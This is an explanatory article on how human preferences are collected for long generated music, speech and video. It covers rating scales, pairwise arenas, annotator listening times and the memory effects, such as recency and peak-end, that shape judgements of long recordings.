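# Collecting human preferences on long audio, music and video outputs

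## What are people asked when they compare long audio, music or video?

Companies and researchers who build generative models for speech, music and video depend on people to judge which model produces better outputs. An output is one generated recording or video that a person judges. A long output lasts about thirty seconds or more, typically one to several minutes, like a song or podcast segment. Annotators are the people who rate or compare outputs, whether paid workers, volunteers or experts. Most methods for collecting these judgments come from older research on telephone lines, audio compression and television, where the recordings usually lasted a few seconds.

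In a common task, a person types a prompt, such as a request for a country song about a lighthouse keeper, and two models each turn it into a three-minute song. The person plays both and votes for the better one. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that collects votes this way. Such a site is called an arena, where visitors vote between the outputs of two unnamed models and the votes produce a ranking. On Music Arena, visitors may play the two tracks in any order and for as long as they like. They do not see how long either track is, and they receive both at the same moment even if one model finished sooner, so that generation speed does not sway the vote. They can answer that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote, and a visitor who picked a winner can download that track.

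The result of each comparison is recorded as a preference label. The most visible use of these labels is in rankings, but developers can also use them to train a reward model, which predicts which output people would prefer. They then adjust the generator until the reward model scores its songs higher. In *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) trace training on preferences in this field to work from 2024 and describe it as an increasingly common stage after a model's main training.

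Researchers also need people's votes to check automatic measures of quality. For most of the time since 2023, the default measure for generated music was the Fréchet Audio Distance, which compares the statistics of a batch of generated audio with those of a reference collection. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that it correlates only weakly with what people prefer, and that no standard evaluation protocol has emerged, particularly for full songs with lyrics.

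### Ratings and pairwise comparisons

In a rating task, the annotator plays one output and gives it a number, usually from 1 to 5. Most such tests follow a scale published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. In ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), 5 means excellent, 4 good, 3 fair, 2 poor and 1 bad. The average of several people's ratings of one output is its mean opinion score (MOS).

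*SongEval* (Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of rating to 2,399 full-length songs, most of them generated by five models. Four annotators with formal musical training gave each song separate scores for overall coherence, memorability, the naturalness of the singer's breathing and phrasing, the clarity of the song's structure, and overall musicality.

Suppose four annotators rate a song's musicality 5, 4, 4 and 3, giving a mean opinion score (MOS) of 4.0. ITU asks testers to publish a 95% confidence interval with every mean. The interval extends on either side of the mean by 1.96 times the standard deviation of the ratings, divided by the square root of the number of annotators. Here the standard deviation is about 0.82, so the interval runs from roughly 3.2 to 4.8. Four annotators are enough to tell a bad song from a good one, but hardly enough to tell a good one from a very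 good one. An average over hundreds of songs from the same model varies much less.

A MOS makes sense only if annotators use the scale consistently, so that a 4 early in the session means the same as a 4 an hour later, and the same as another person's 4. The ITU warns that ratings from most of its methods shift with the range of material in the test, so testers should not read them as absolute values. A model with a MOS of 4.0 in one study is therefore not necessarily better than a model with 3.7 in another. Kim and colleagues likewise say that in music, the meaning of a MOS varies with the listening interface, the set of models and the choice of annotators.

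Averaging also treats differences between annotators as noise around a shared quality, which may be reasonable for hiss on a telephone line. For songs, averaging is a decision about what to measure. Yao and colleagues state openly that their scores should approximate the consensus of expert musicians, not anyone's personal taste.

In a pairwise comparison, the annotator says which of two outputs is better. Annotators don't need a consistent rating scale, since a harsh one and a lenient one can still choose the same output. Some versions also ask how much better or worse one output is, and the ITU provides a seven-step scale for this, from −3 (much worse) through 0 (the same) to +3 (much better).

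In a pairwise comparison, the annotator must remember the first output until the second one ends, and must combine melody, voice, lyrics and sound quality into a single verdict. If the annotator can only pick a winner, the result doesn't show how good either output is, because one of two bad songs will still win. The "both are bad" button on Music Arena recovers some of that information. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, and ten models make 45 pairs for each prompt. ITU accepts that testers may have to divide the pairs among annotators or have only a sample of them judged.

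### From votes to scores

A pile of votes is not yet a ranking, because model A may have met weak opponents and model B strong ones. The usual remedy, and the one Kim and colleagues plan for their leaderboard, is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each generative model one score, s, and turns the difference between two scores into the chance that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

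Suppose model A has a score of 1.5 and model B has a score of 1.0. The difference is 0.5, exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, and 1/(1 + 0.61) is about 0.62, so A should win about 62 votes in 100. If a third model, C, has a score of 0.5, B should also beat C about 62% of the time, and A, with a lead of 1.0, should beat C about 73% of the time. To build the ranking, a computer searches for the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

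The formula assumes that one number per model is enough, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If jazz listeners prefer A and hip-hop listeners prefer B, the scores reflect whichever group voted more. The basic formula also doesn't cover ties, so whoever computes the ranking has to decide whether to drop them or count them as half a win for each side.

A reward model uses the same formula, except that a neural network computes each output's score from the audio or video itself. Training uses pairs that people have voted on and adjusts the network so that the formula gives a high probability to the output that won.

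Errors in a reward matter because the generator is trained to maximize it. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe a case in which training with a reward pushed systems that improvise alongside a musician toward coherent but repetitive music. Listeners can't hear repetition over minutes in a ten-second excerpt, which is one reason to collect labels on whole songs.

Labels on whole songs are also limited, because a vote between two three-minute songs records which one won but not which part decided the vote or why. The loser may have had a harsh voice from the first line, or it may have become incoherent in the last half-minute. A reward model can learn to tell such cases apart with enough votes, but each vote adds very little information even though it covers six minutes of music. Music Arena therefore invites voters to explain their choice in a few words, and Kim and colleagues also store when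 each visitor pressed play and pause.

All of this assumes that different people would give similar answers. The simplest check is the agreement rate, which is how often two annotators who judged the same pair gave the same answer. Some agreement happens by chance. Two annotators who toss coins agree half the time, and two who each press A 90% of the time without listening agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

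Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of the annotators' observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all their answers at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. If votes split evenly between A and B, chance would produce 50% disagreement, so annotators who agree on 75% of the pairs have an alpha of about 0.5. The two who press A without listening have an alpha of about 0, even though they agree on 82% of the pairs. For 1-to-5 ratings, alpha can also count 1 versus 5 as a larger disagreement than 4 versus 5.

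### Test methods built for ten seconds

Three ITU standards, all still in force, shaped how people run these tests, and all three are written for short material. One of them, *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), known to engineers as P.800, covers telephone speech. Its listening tests use simple, unconnected sentences of about two to three seconds each.

The main standard for audio is ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), better known as MUSHRA. The listener hears an original recording and grades several processed versions of it, with an unmarked copy of the original and at least two deliberately muffled copies mixed in. ITU recommends excerpts of about 10 seconds, preferably no longer than 12. Short excerpts tire listeners less and let them compare a larger part of the material. ITU warns that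 grades for longer excerpts depend mainly on the beginning and end, or on a short passage that the listener happened to play in a loop. It asks testers who need more time, for example to follow a sound that moves slowly through space, to justify it in their report.

Television tests also use 10-second clips. In one standard procedure, viewers see the original for 10 seconds, a grey screen for 3 and the processed version for 10, then vote during another 5 to 11 seconds of grey. The whole judgement takes about half a minute. According to the ITU, experience suggests that showing either version for longer than 10 seconds does not help viewers grade it.

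That finding applies when viewers know what the picture ought to look like and are searching for damage, which ten seconds of suitable material is enough to show. A song made from a text prompt has no original to compare it with, and some of what makes it good or bad exists only at the scale of minutes. Yao and colleagues ask about two qualities that listeners can't judge from a ten-second excerpt. Coherence means continuity from the intro through verse and chorus to the outro, and structure means whether a listener can recognise the sections and whether their order makes sense.

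Television engineers had a similar problem when digital compression arrived. The faults it causes come and go with the content of the scene, and ITU concluded that 10 seconds was too short for viewers to judge the quality of a real service. For such material it added continuous rating, in which viewers move a slider throughout playback, and it asks for programme segments of at least five minutes. The standards therefore include a method for long material, but viewers use it to rate one programme from moment to moment, not to judge which of two different programmes is better.

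Meanwhile, the recordings people rate have become longer. Yao and colleagues report that clips average 0.36 minutes (about 22 seconds) in MusicEval, a set of generated instrumental music, and 1.77 minutes in AES-Natural, which mixes music with speech and other sounds. Songs in their own collection, SongEval, average 3.51 minutes, and a few run to eight. An annotator rating one of these songs hears about twenty times as much audio as a MUSHRA excerpt contains.

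Long outputs demand more attention and memory from the annotator and, most obviously, more time. A person can take in two images at a glance, but needs six minutes to hear two three-minute songs once each, because the songs can't be played at the same time. Two silent videos can run side by side, which ITU allows when the tester has two well-matched screens.

Annotators have to pay attention throughout, even during dull stretches, because a wrong word or a sudden change of voice may come at any point. If their minds wander for twenty seconds, they may miss the detail that should have decided their vote, and no one will be able to tell from the label.

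Comparing two songs differs from the older tests mainly in how much it relies on memory. In one of the television procedures, a viewer who sits alone may switch back and forth between two versions of the same scene until satisfied, typically two or three times for up to 10 seconds each. Both versions show the same thing at the same moment, so the difference is easy to see. Two songs from one prompt have different melodies, different words and choruses in different places, so switching between them doesn't give the annotator matching passages to compare. When the second song ends, the annotator heard the opening of the first six minutes ago and has to compare the second song with a memory of the first.

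An annotator can reduce all of these burdens by stopping early. On a site where visitors can play as much of each song as they like, they may vote between two three-minute songs after hearing only a small part of each.

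## How long does a comparison take, and how much do annotators play?

Suppose a research team has 1,000 pairs of three-minute songs and wants three annotators to judge each pair. Playing both songs in full takes six minutes, so the 3,000 comparisons need 300 hours of playback, or seven and a half working weeks for one person. If annotators hear a 10-second clip of each song instead, each comparison takes 20 seconds and the total is less than 17 hours. Both totals exclude the time annotators spend reading the prompt, replaying passages and writing down their reasons.

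The easiest way to reduce listening time is to shorten the outputs. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) clipped every track to 10 seconds. Each participant answered three questions about which of two clips they preferred and three about how well the clips matched a text description, for a total of two minutes of playback. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,600 comparisons in the resulting dataset. At 20 seconds each, they took about 87 hours of playback, compared with the 1,560 hours that full three-minute tracks would have taken.

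A reader can't tell from a win rate whether the voters heard whole songs or ten seconds of each. Modrzejewski and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a listening test specify how long the excerpts were and whether they came from longer outputs.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found a similar trade-off in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, where they trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people to compare video clips one or two seconds long. Longer clips helped more per comparison but less per unit of footage. If the same were true of songs, a team with a fixed number of listening hours would do best with many short clips, and a team with a fixed number of votes would do best with long ones. But short clips only work if they contain what people are supposed to judge, and ten seconds is too short to judge a song's structure, even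 though one second of video is enough to show a robot stumbling.

### What full listening costs

Some teams have asked annotators to play the whole song. For SongEval, Yao and colleagues asked 16 annotators to hear each song in full before setting the five sliders. Four ratings for each of 2,399 songs add up to 9,596 ratings and about 560 hours of playback. If the annotators shared the songs evenly, each one played about 600 songs, or 35 hours of audio. An outside team that specialises in audio annotation was hired to check the annotators' qualifications, manage the work and monitor consistency.

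Each annotator received $5 per song. The songs average about three and a half minutes, so that is roughly $85 per hour of music, not counting the time needed to enter scores. At $5 each, all 9,596 ratings cost just under $48,000. Yao and colleagues report a total of about $48,000, but they describe it as the cost of generating the songs and obtaining access rights. That description is probably a mistake, because they put subscriptions to the three commercial generators at about $30 each.

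A flat fee per song also gives annotators a reason to stop early. Someone who rates each song after one minute earns about three times as much per hour as someone who listens to the whole song. Yao and colleagues don't mention any lock on the sliders, so whether annotators heard whole songs seems to have depended on their training and the outside team's checks.

Generated speech can run much longer than a song. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VIBEVOICE Technical Report*, describe a Microsoft system that produces conversations of up to 90 minutes with as many as four speakers. They compared two versions of it with four rival models. Twenty-four annotators rated each model's recordings of eight scripted conversations. Each model's recordings totaled about an hour, so each annotator heard about six hours of speech and the group heard about 144.

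Peng and colleagues kept the test this small because listening takes a lot of time and labour. The conversations averaged seven or eight minutes, about a twelfth of the length the system can produce. Adding one 90-minute script would have taken each annotator another nine hours.

The test's small size also limits precision, so the order of the two best models remains uncertain after 144 hours of listening. They scored 3.75 and 3.65 out of 5 for listeners' overall preference. Each score averages 192 ratings (24 annotators times eight conversations) with a standard deviation of about one point. Even if all 192 ratings were independent, each average would have a margin of error of around 0.15, which is larger than the gap between the models. The ratings are not fully independent, because they cover only eight scripts.

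*OmniMem* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three models that generate 60-second videos. Fifteen evaluators each judged 50 sets of three videos, which takes two and a half hours if they play each video once, one at a time. Each viewing of a set produced three labels, because the evaluators separately picked the best video for following the prompts, for overall quality and for consistency over the full minute.

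Choosing the best of three videos also saves playback. Annotators watch three minutes of video in total and learn which one beats both others. Comparing them in pairs would take three comparisons and six minutes, although it would also show which one came second.

Zhao and colleagues' published protocol doesn't require evaluators to watch each video to the end. This may matter little for judging overall quality, but it matters a great deal for consistency. Evaluators had to check whether a person or object still looked the same after a long absence, and someone who stopped halfway might never have seen it return.

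Music Arena doesn't pay annotators. Its visitors vote in exchange for free music, whereas an ordinary listening study on a crowdsourcing site costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, according to Kim and colleagues. A language model first checks each prompt. It rejects requests that are harmful or refer to copyrighted music, and sends the others only to generators that can meet their requirements, such as for vocals or a particular track length.

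The site gets fewer usable labels than votes. Ma and colleagues started with 2,800 of the site's logged comparisons, from up to December 2025, and had 1,340 left after removing failed generations, ties and votes for "both are bad". Kim and colleagues expect their visitors to be mostly Americans and AI enthusiasts. A site that relies on volunteers also has little power to make them listen to six minutes of music before they vote.

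### How much people play when they may stop

For the CMI-Pref dataset, Ma and colleagues had 31 expert annotators compare 4,027 pairs of generated tracks and recorded their listening time. This is the total playback time an annotator spends on one output before voting, including replays. For each pair, annotators chose the more musical track and the one that better followed the prompt, rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5, and wrote a short explanation.

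The outputs lasted 69.4 seconds on average, but the median was only 30 seconds because many older generators produce short tracks. Listening time averaged 22.8 seconds, with a median of 13.5. The listening figures exclude eight records of more than 500 seconds, which probably came from pages left open.

On average, annotators played about a third of an output's length. They listened for about 51 hours in total. Hearing every output in full would have taken around 155 hours, assuming the outputs they voted on were as long, on average, as those in the whole collection. Half of the listening times were under 14 seconds, even though the annotators were experts and were instructed to assess overall coherence and consider how the music's structure progressed.

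Annotators tended to play longer outputs for longer, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between an output's length and its listening time was 0.279, so length accounts for only about 8% of the variation in listening time (0.279 squared). Some of that may be because nobody can play a ten-second output for a minute without replaying it.

Ma and colleagues conclude that annotators put more effort into harder comparisons. A few seconds are enough when one track has a harsh, broken voice from the first bar and the other sounds professional, but annotators listen longer when both sound good. On this view, stopping early loses nothing and even puts less strain on the annotator's memory.

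A more worrying explanation is that annotators judge only the opening. The two explanations can both be true, because an annotator may stop when they feel certain, but that certainty rests only on what they have heard. Someone who stops a song at 0:20 can't know that the singer's voice changes at 2:10, so the comparison seems easy to them.

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues gave a reward model either the first 10 or the first 120 seconds of each output and checked how often it picked the output people had judged better. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the results for outputs at least a minute long, using people's musicality votes from CMI-Pref and their overall votes from Music Arena.

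| Source of votes | Output length | Pairs | Correct from first 10 seconds | Correct from first 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music Arena | 1 to 2 minutes | 531 | 64.2% | 81.1% |
| Music Arena | 2 minutes or more | 600 | 59.5% | 67.3% |
| CMI-Pref | 1 to 2 minutes | 73 | 87.7% | 90.4% |
| CMI-Pref | 2 minutes or more | 154 | 76.0% | 73.7% |

For the longest outputs in CMI-Pref, the first ten seconds predicted the votes as well as the first two minutes did. The difference of 2.3 percentage points amounts to three or four pairs, well within chance. We would expect this result if annotators based their votes on the openings, but also if they listened to everything and the openings were typical of the whole tracks.

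On Music Arena, the extra audio helped the reward model considerably, even though the site lets people vote after hearing very little. Many visitors probably listened past the opening. It's also possible that they didn't, and that two minutes of audio gave the model a steadier estimate of qualities visitors could already hear at the start. The model received no audio past the two-minute mark, so the experiment can't show whether endings affected the votes.

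Ma and colleagues already have some of the data that could separate the two explanations. They collected a confidence score with every vote and told annotators that, for musicality, it should reflect the size of the quality gap. If effort follows difficulty, annotators should have listened longest to the pairs they were least confident about. Ma and colleagues state the difficulty explanation but don't report this check.

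Even a clear result would not show whether early stopping changes the labels, because annotators could listen longer to hard pairs and still miss the endings. To find out, researchers would need other annotators to play the same pairs in full. Some votes would differ anyway, since fresh annotators matched CMI-Pref's original labels on only about three-quarters of the test pairs. The researchers would have to compare the early-stopping group with a full-listening group, and two full-listening groups with each other. If the first comparison produced more disagreement, especially on long outputs, early stopping would be changing the labels.

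A researcher could run a cheaper test by deliberately spoiling the last thirty seconds of a good song and pairing it with a slightly weaker, undamaged song. If annotators choose the spoiled song more often when they may stop early than when they must listen to the end, they are judging without hearing the ending.

Total listening time also doesn't show which parts people played. Twenty seconds could mean the first 20 seconds, or five seconds each from the intro, a verse, the chorus and the ending. The second pattern gives a much better picture of a song. Music Arena's play and pause records could show which pattern is more common, but CMI-Pref's averages can't. Those averages also combine the two outputs in each pair, so they don't show whether annotators stopped the second one early.

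### How quickly people know what they like

Psychologists have found that people form opinions about music very quickly. In *Rapid Timing of Musical Aesthetic Judgments*, Belfi, Kasdan and colleagues (2018) played listeners excerpts of classical, jazz and electronic music. They used a method called gating, cutting the excerpts to lengths from a quarter of a second to ten seconds to find out how much people need to hear before they can judge. Listeners needed about half a second for unfamiliar clips and three-quarters of a second for familiar ones.

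In another experiment, Belfi and colleagues had people judge 60-second excerpts continuously as they played. Judgments of the most-liked and least-liked pieces diverged within three seconds. Belfi and colleagues describe these early judgments as initial gut-level decisions and found that genre and familiarity influence them.

People also recognise the emotional character of music quickly. *Emotion in Motion*, a paper on emotional responses to music, describes a 2005 experiment by Bigand, Filipic and Lalitte in which participants grouped musical excerpts by the emotions they provoked. People who heard one second of each piece formed much the same groups as people who heard far longer excerpts, some over four minutes long. The paper warns that such quick sorting may not represent the full experience of music, which changes over time.

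A New York University team tested whether people's early judgments of a song hold once they have heard all of it. About 650 students and New York residents heard more than 250 complete songs, along with excerpts of 5, 10 or 15 seconds (Medical Xpress, 2023). The excerpts came from intros, verses, choruses and outros, so the team could also see whether the choice of passage mattered. The main finding is the headline of Technology Networks' article, *Deciding Whether We Like a Song Only Takes a Few Seconds*.

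This research helps explain CMI-Pref's short listening times, since an annotator who moves on after 13 seconds has had far more time than people need to decide whether they like a song. It also gives some support to Ma and colleagues' explanation, because a listener's quick verdict on an ordinary song is often a good guide to their later one.

Belfi and colleagues' three-second result concerns the pieces that listeners liked most and least, so it gives much less support for early voting when annotators compare two leading models. Those comparisons matter most for ranking good models, and they usually involve outputs of similar quality, which annotators may not be able to rank even after thirty seconds.

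The songs also differed. The New York team's material included songs from the Billboard charts, which professional musicians and producers had finished and chosen to release. A hit that opens well rarely gets much worse after two minutes, but a generated song may, so its opening is a less reliable sample of the rest. To test whether early verdicts on generated songs can be trusted, someone would have to repeat the New York experiment with them and include songs that get worse as they go on.

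### Minimum playing times

Platforms can require people to play a minimum amount of each output before voting. Music Arena, as Kim and colleagues described it in 2025, unlocked its voting buttons after a visitor had played four seconds of each track. For two three-minute songs, that is eight seconds out of six minutes, or about 2%.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs another music arena, where most tracks last about three minutes. Its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* requires voters to listen to at least 10 seconds of each track, or about 6% of a three-minute song. Members of the public can vote, but the company's ranking uses only votes from private evaluators it has approved. This gives the company more control over whose votes count than an open site has, but the evaluators can still vote after hearing only 10 seconds of each track.

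Artificial Analysis says it set the ten-second minimum so that votes reflect the overall audio and not a first impression. Ten seconds is too short for that, though the rule does prevent voting without listening at all. Belfi and colleagues' listeners had formed a first impression within three seconds, so an evaluator can easily have one by the time the vote unlocks. In a song with a long instrumental introduction, the ten seconds may even end before the singer comes in, although the company ranks vocal music separately.

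Low minimum listening times let evaluators cast more votes. An evaluator who plays ten seconds of each track can vote every 20 seconds, not counting the time spent deciding, or 18 times in the six minutes that one full comparison takes. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so 18 times as many votes cut the margin of error to about a quarter.

But extra votes reduce only random error. Suppose a model's songs have excellent openings but regularly get much worse after two minutes. If most evaluators stop listening before then, the model will rank too high, and more votes of the same kind will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Training on such votes would reward good openings and do little to improve the rest of the song.

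Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter rule in *MTalk-Bench*, where people compared the spoken replies of voice assistants. Their website kept each page open for at least as long as all the audio on it lasted. This removes most of the incentive to rush, which was a concern because annotators earned a fixed amount per valid judgment or group of judgments (1.5 to 2 yuan for students).

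A timer doesn't ensure that annotators listen, however, since they can start the audio, read something else and vote when the time is up. Du and colleagues therefore also required a written reason for each vote. They used a script to flag reasons that ignored the instructions, then had experts look for spam and copied text. They kept 1,602 of the 1,912 comparisons, discarding 16%.

A full-length timer adds little time when replies are short. With three-minute songs, it brings the total back to 300 hours for 1,000 pairs, or more if researchers have to replace discarded votes. A platform could instead require annotators to play particular passages, such as the opening, a chorus and the ending, but someone then has to decide which passages matter.

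Recording listening time takes almost no extra work, because the website already controls the player. If researchers published listening times with each vote, others could check whether a model's lead shrinks among voters who heard most of both songs. They could also give less weight to votes cast after ten seconds on three-minute songs.

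## How do people turn several minutes into one judgement?

An annotator who plays a whole song still has to reduce three minutes of impressions to one answer. Continuous ratings capture those impressions as a curve over time. A retrospective rating is a single judgment people give after the output ends. Preference labels are usually retrospective, since annotators vote after playing the outputs and nobody records what they thought along the way.

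Experiments have found that people give some moments more weight than a plain average would when they judge an experience as a whole. The last part often influences the overall judgment more than earlier parts do (the recency effect), so ten bad seconds may lower a song's rating more at the end than at the beginning. The most intense moment, such as the worst fault in a video or the most moving passage in a song, also has extra influence. How long a good or bad part lasts matters much less than one would expect (duration neglect).

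The ideas come largely from 1990s work by Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson, Donald Redelmeier and others, which Rozin, Rozin and Goldberg (2004) review in *The Feeling of Music Past*. In one experiment, people held one hand in water at 14°C for a minute. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. In a study of plotless film clips, viewers gave 90 seconds of ocean waves the same rating as 30 seconds. The strongest and final moments together best predicted their ratings of pleasant clips, a pattern known as the peak-end rule.

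Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled the research on the peak-end rule in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*. They found a large effect that held across the conditions they examined and was stronger than the effects of duration or the beginning.

### Late faults in television pictures

In *Recency effect in the subjective assessment of digitally-coded television pictures*, Aldridge (1995) showed viewers digitally compressed sequences of 10 and 30 seconds, at data rates from 1 to 7.5 megabits per second. The longer sequences had a more realistic range of good and bad moments. Moving the same fault from the first 10 seconds of a 30-second sequence to the last 10 typically changed the rating by about half a point on a 5-point scale. Aldridge thought limited working memory was the probable cause.

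Half a point is a large difference in this kind of test. The two best systems in Peng and colleagues' speech study were only 0.10 points apart. If two models made equally bad mistakes, one early and the other late, a half-point effect could easily determine which ranked higher.

Hands and Avons (2001), in *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality*, report five experiments on the position, duration and severity of picture faults. Viewers rated 30-second sequences lower when the worst picture quality came at the end than when it came at the beginning. The best predictor of a rating was how bad the picture got at its worst. The duration of a fault had little effect, so a short burst of severe damage lowered ratings nearly as much as a longer one.

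The recency effect disappeared when Hands and Avons had viewers rate the picture continuously. Recency therefore depends on what people are doing while they watch. Viewers who have to form an opinion every few seconds can probably draw on those opinions at the end, whereas viewers who only watch have to reconstruct the beginning. Annotators in an ordinary pairwise comparison also have to reconstruct it, unless they take notes.

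### A formula for forgetting

Hamberg and de Ridder (1999), in *Time-varying Image Quality*, tried to predict retrospective ratings from continuous ones. Viewers rated a three-minute compressed video continuously and also gave overall ratings to segments of it lasting 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds. Their model gives recent moments more weight, with exponential decay over time, and raises impairments to a power so that severe faults count disproportionately. The best fit had a time constant of 26 seconds and a power of 3.

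A formula with these ingredients looks like this, where I(t) is how impaired the picture seems at second t and T is the length of the video:

overall impairment = [ Σ w(t) · I(t)³ / Σ w(t) ]^(1/3), with w(t) = exp(−(T − t)/26)

The weight w is 1 at the last moment, about 0.37 for a moment 26 seconds earlier, and about 0.14 for one 52 seconds earlier. Cubing the impairments makes a fault twice as severe count eight times as much. The cube root then returns the result to the original scale.

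With the forgetting term alone, the last 26 seconds of a 180-second video carry about 63% of the total weight, and the first minute carries about 1%. The weight is spread more evenly in shorter videos. In a 30-second sequence like Aldridge's, the last 10 seconds carry about 47% and the first 10 about 22%.

The cubing partly offsets the forgetting. A fault twice as severe as a later one contributes just as much to the total if it comes 54 seconds earlier, because the weight falls to an eighth in that time and cubing turns double the severity into eight times the contribution. Suppose a three-minute video has a mild impairment of 1 throughout, except for ten seconds at 4. The plain average is about 1.2 wherever those ten seconds fall. The formula gives 1.0 if they come at the very start, 1.2 if they run from 1:30 to 1:40, and 2.8 if they come at the end.

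The same arithmetic produces something close to duration neglect. If the bad passage at the end lasts 20 seconds instead of 10, the overall impairment rises from 2.8 to 3.3. If it stays at 10 seconds but is twice as severe, the overall impairment rises to 5.5. Hands and Avons likewise found that severity predicts ratings and duration hardly does. Hamberg and de Ridder also conclude that viewers rely mostly on the worst events.

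The constants are less reliable than the general shape. They come from one three-minute video, and three of the four segment lengths were a minute or less, so a time constant of 26 seconds could easily be wrong for other material. Engineers tend to refit this kind of formula. For instance, *An Efficient Human Visual System Based Quality Metric for 3D Video* (2018) combines frame-by-frame quality scores using an exponential recency weight and a power, and fits both constants to its own training videos. It also cites a comparison in which this method beat plain averaging and the average of the last few frames.

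### Viewers who don't fit the pattern

Group averages can hide people who behave in opposite ways. In *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming*, Duanmu, Liu and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of 1,350 videos, each about 30 seconds long, with the changes in picture quality and the pauses that happen on a poor internet connection. They kept the data from 92 viewers. To measure recency for each person, they compared ratings of videos with a poor first segment and videos with a poor last segment that had about the same average picture quality.

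About 60% of the viewers gave more weight to the end, while others favored the beginning or were neutral. If position made no difference, chance would still put roughly half of the viewers on each side, so 60% suggests a moderate tendency. Because viewers differ, two careful annotators could watch the same pair of videos in full and disagree because one of them cares more about the opening.

Inattention may explain some of the weight that raters give to beginnings. In a pilot test, Duanmu and colleagues found that viewers of half-minute videos gradually lost interest and paid attention only to the first few segments. They therefore made viewers press a key whenever playback paused, and discarded ratings from anyone who missed a pause. People who rate three-minute songs rarely have to pass such a check, so their votes may depend on the opening even when the whole song has played.

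The same experiment suggests that duration neglect has limits, at least for interruptions that make people wait. Longer pauses lowered the ratings, but the decline began to level off at about two seconds. At about six seconds the ratings started to fall faster again, which Duanmu and colleagues attribute to viewers losing patience.

Bampis, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Perceptually Optimized End-to-end Adaptive Video Streaming*, found a similar flattening after about four seconds of pauses. Their database, LIVE-NFLX-II, has slider and retrospective ratings from 65 people, who each watched 150 videos of about 25 seconds. The slider ratings showed clear differences between four streaming methods in the opening seconds, when most of the pauses occurred. The retrospective ratings were much closer together, suggesting that viewers had either forgiven or forgotten the bad starts by the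 end.

To check for recency, Bampis and colleagues correlated the slider ratings at each second with the final ratings. The correlation was 0.58 between the fourth and fifth seconds and 0.94 twenty seconds later. Recency would produce this rise, but the result isn't conclusive, because viewers may have used the slider to rate the video so far. In that case, the slider ratings would approach the final rating even if viewers weighted every second equally.

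Recency effects are harder to detect over several days. In *Multi-episodic Perceived Quality of an Audio-on-Demand Service* (Guse, Hohlfeld and colleagues, 2020), 93 people listened to an audiobook in parts of six to eight minutes, twice a day for six days. On some days the sound was severely degraded. Participants who heard the bad sound on day 4 rated the service 4.1 on a 7-point scale at the end of day 6, compared with 3.6 for those who heard it on day 6. Ratings were 3.0 when the sound was bad on days 4 and 5, and 2.5 when it was bad on days 5 and 6.

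Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.136 and p = 0.087). But both were in the direction expected from a recency effect, and with only 13 to 18 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of half a point. It provides better evidence about duration. One bad day at the end lowered the rating from 4.7 to 3.6, two lowered it to 2.5, and three lowered it only slightly further, to 2.4. Guse and colleagues also mention earlier experiments over several days in which giving the worst episode extra weight made predictions less accurate.

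### What people remember of music

The television and streaming studies all concern technical faults, while music researchers have mostly asked how emotionally intense a piece felt. Rozin and colleagues played 20 students 13 excerpts, from Mozart and Wagner to Queen and James Brown, plus a favourite piece that each student brought. The excerpts lasted 23 to 76 seconds. During a second hearing, students pressed a pressure-sensitive button harder when the music felt more intense, then pressed it once more afterwards to rate the intensity of the whole excerpt.

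*How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, by Schäfer and colleagues (2014), used longer and less familiar music. Fifty-four psychology students moved a slider while they listened to 11 complete songs, lasting from three to nearly eight minutes. They rated each song overall only after hearing all of them, with a 20-second excerpt of each as a reminder. The delay was meant to reduce recency effects.

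The table shows how closely different parts of the curve matched the overall rating, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

| Part of the curve | Rozin and colleagues | Schäfer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all moments | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Peak | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| End | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Peak and end combined | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Beginning | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The ending predicted remembered intensity much better than the beginning in both studies, and the peak and the plain average also predicted it well. These measures overlap heavily, because a song with a high peak usually has a high average. When Schäfer and colleagues put the average and the peak-end measure into one statistical model, the average had more than twice the weight (0.59 compared with 0.26). People seemed to average the whole song and then adjust for its strongest and last moments.

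Duration again mattered little. In the experiment by Rozin and colleagues, the correlation between an excerpt's length and its remembered intensity was only 0.08. They also played a passage from a Purcell aria with and without its repeat, and listeners remembered both versions as equally intense. Duration may matter more for most songs, which vary more than a repeated passage does. Rozin and colleagues cite research on pain in which people neglected duration when the sensation was constant but less so when it varied.

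*How Momentary Affect Impacts Retrospective Evaluations of Musical Experiences* describes two later experiments that tested the peak-end rule more strictly. In them, 123 people heard six solo piano pieces, each about two minutes long. In the first experiment, the average was the best single predictor for every piece, and adding the peak-end measure explained between 0.2% and 6% more of the variation in ratings, depending on the piece. In the second, the average was the best predictor for only three of the six pieces. For one slow Beethoven piece, the best predictor was how familiar it seemed.

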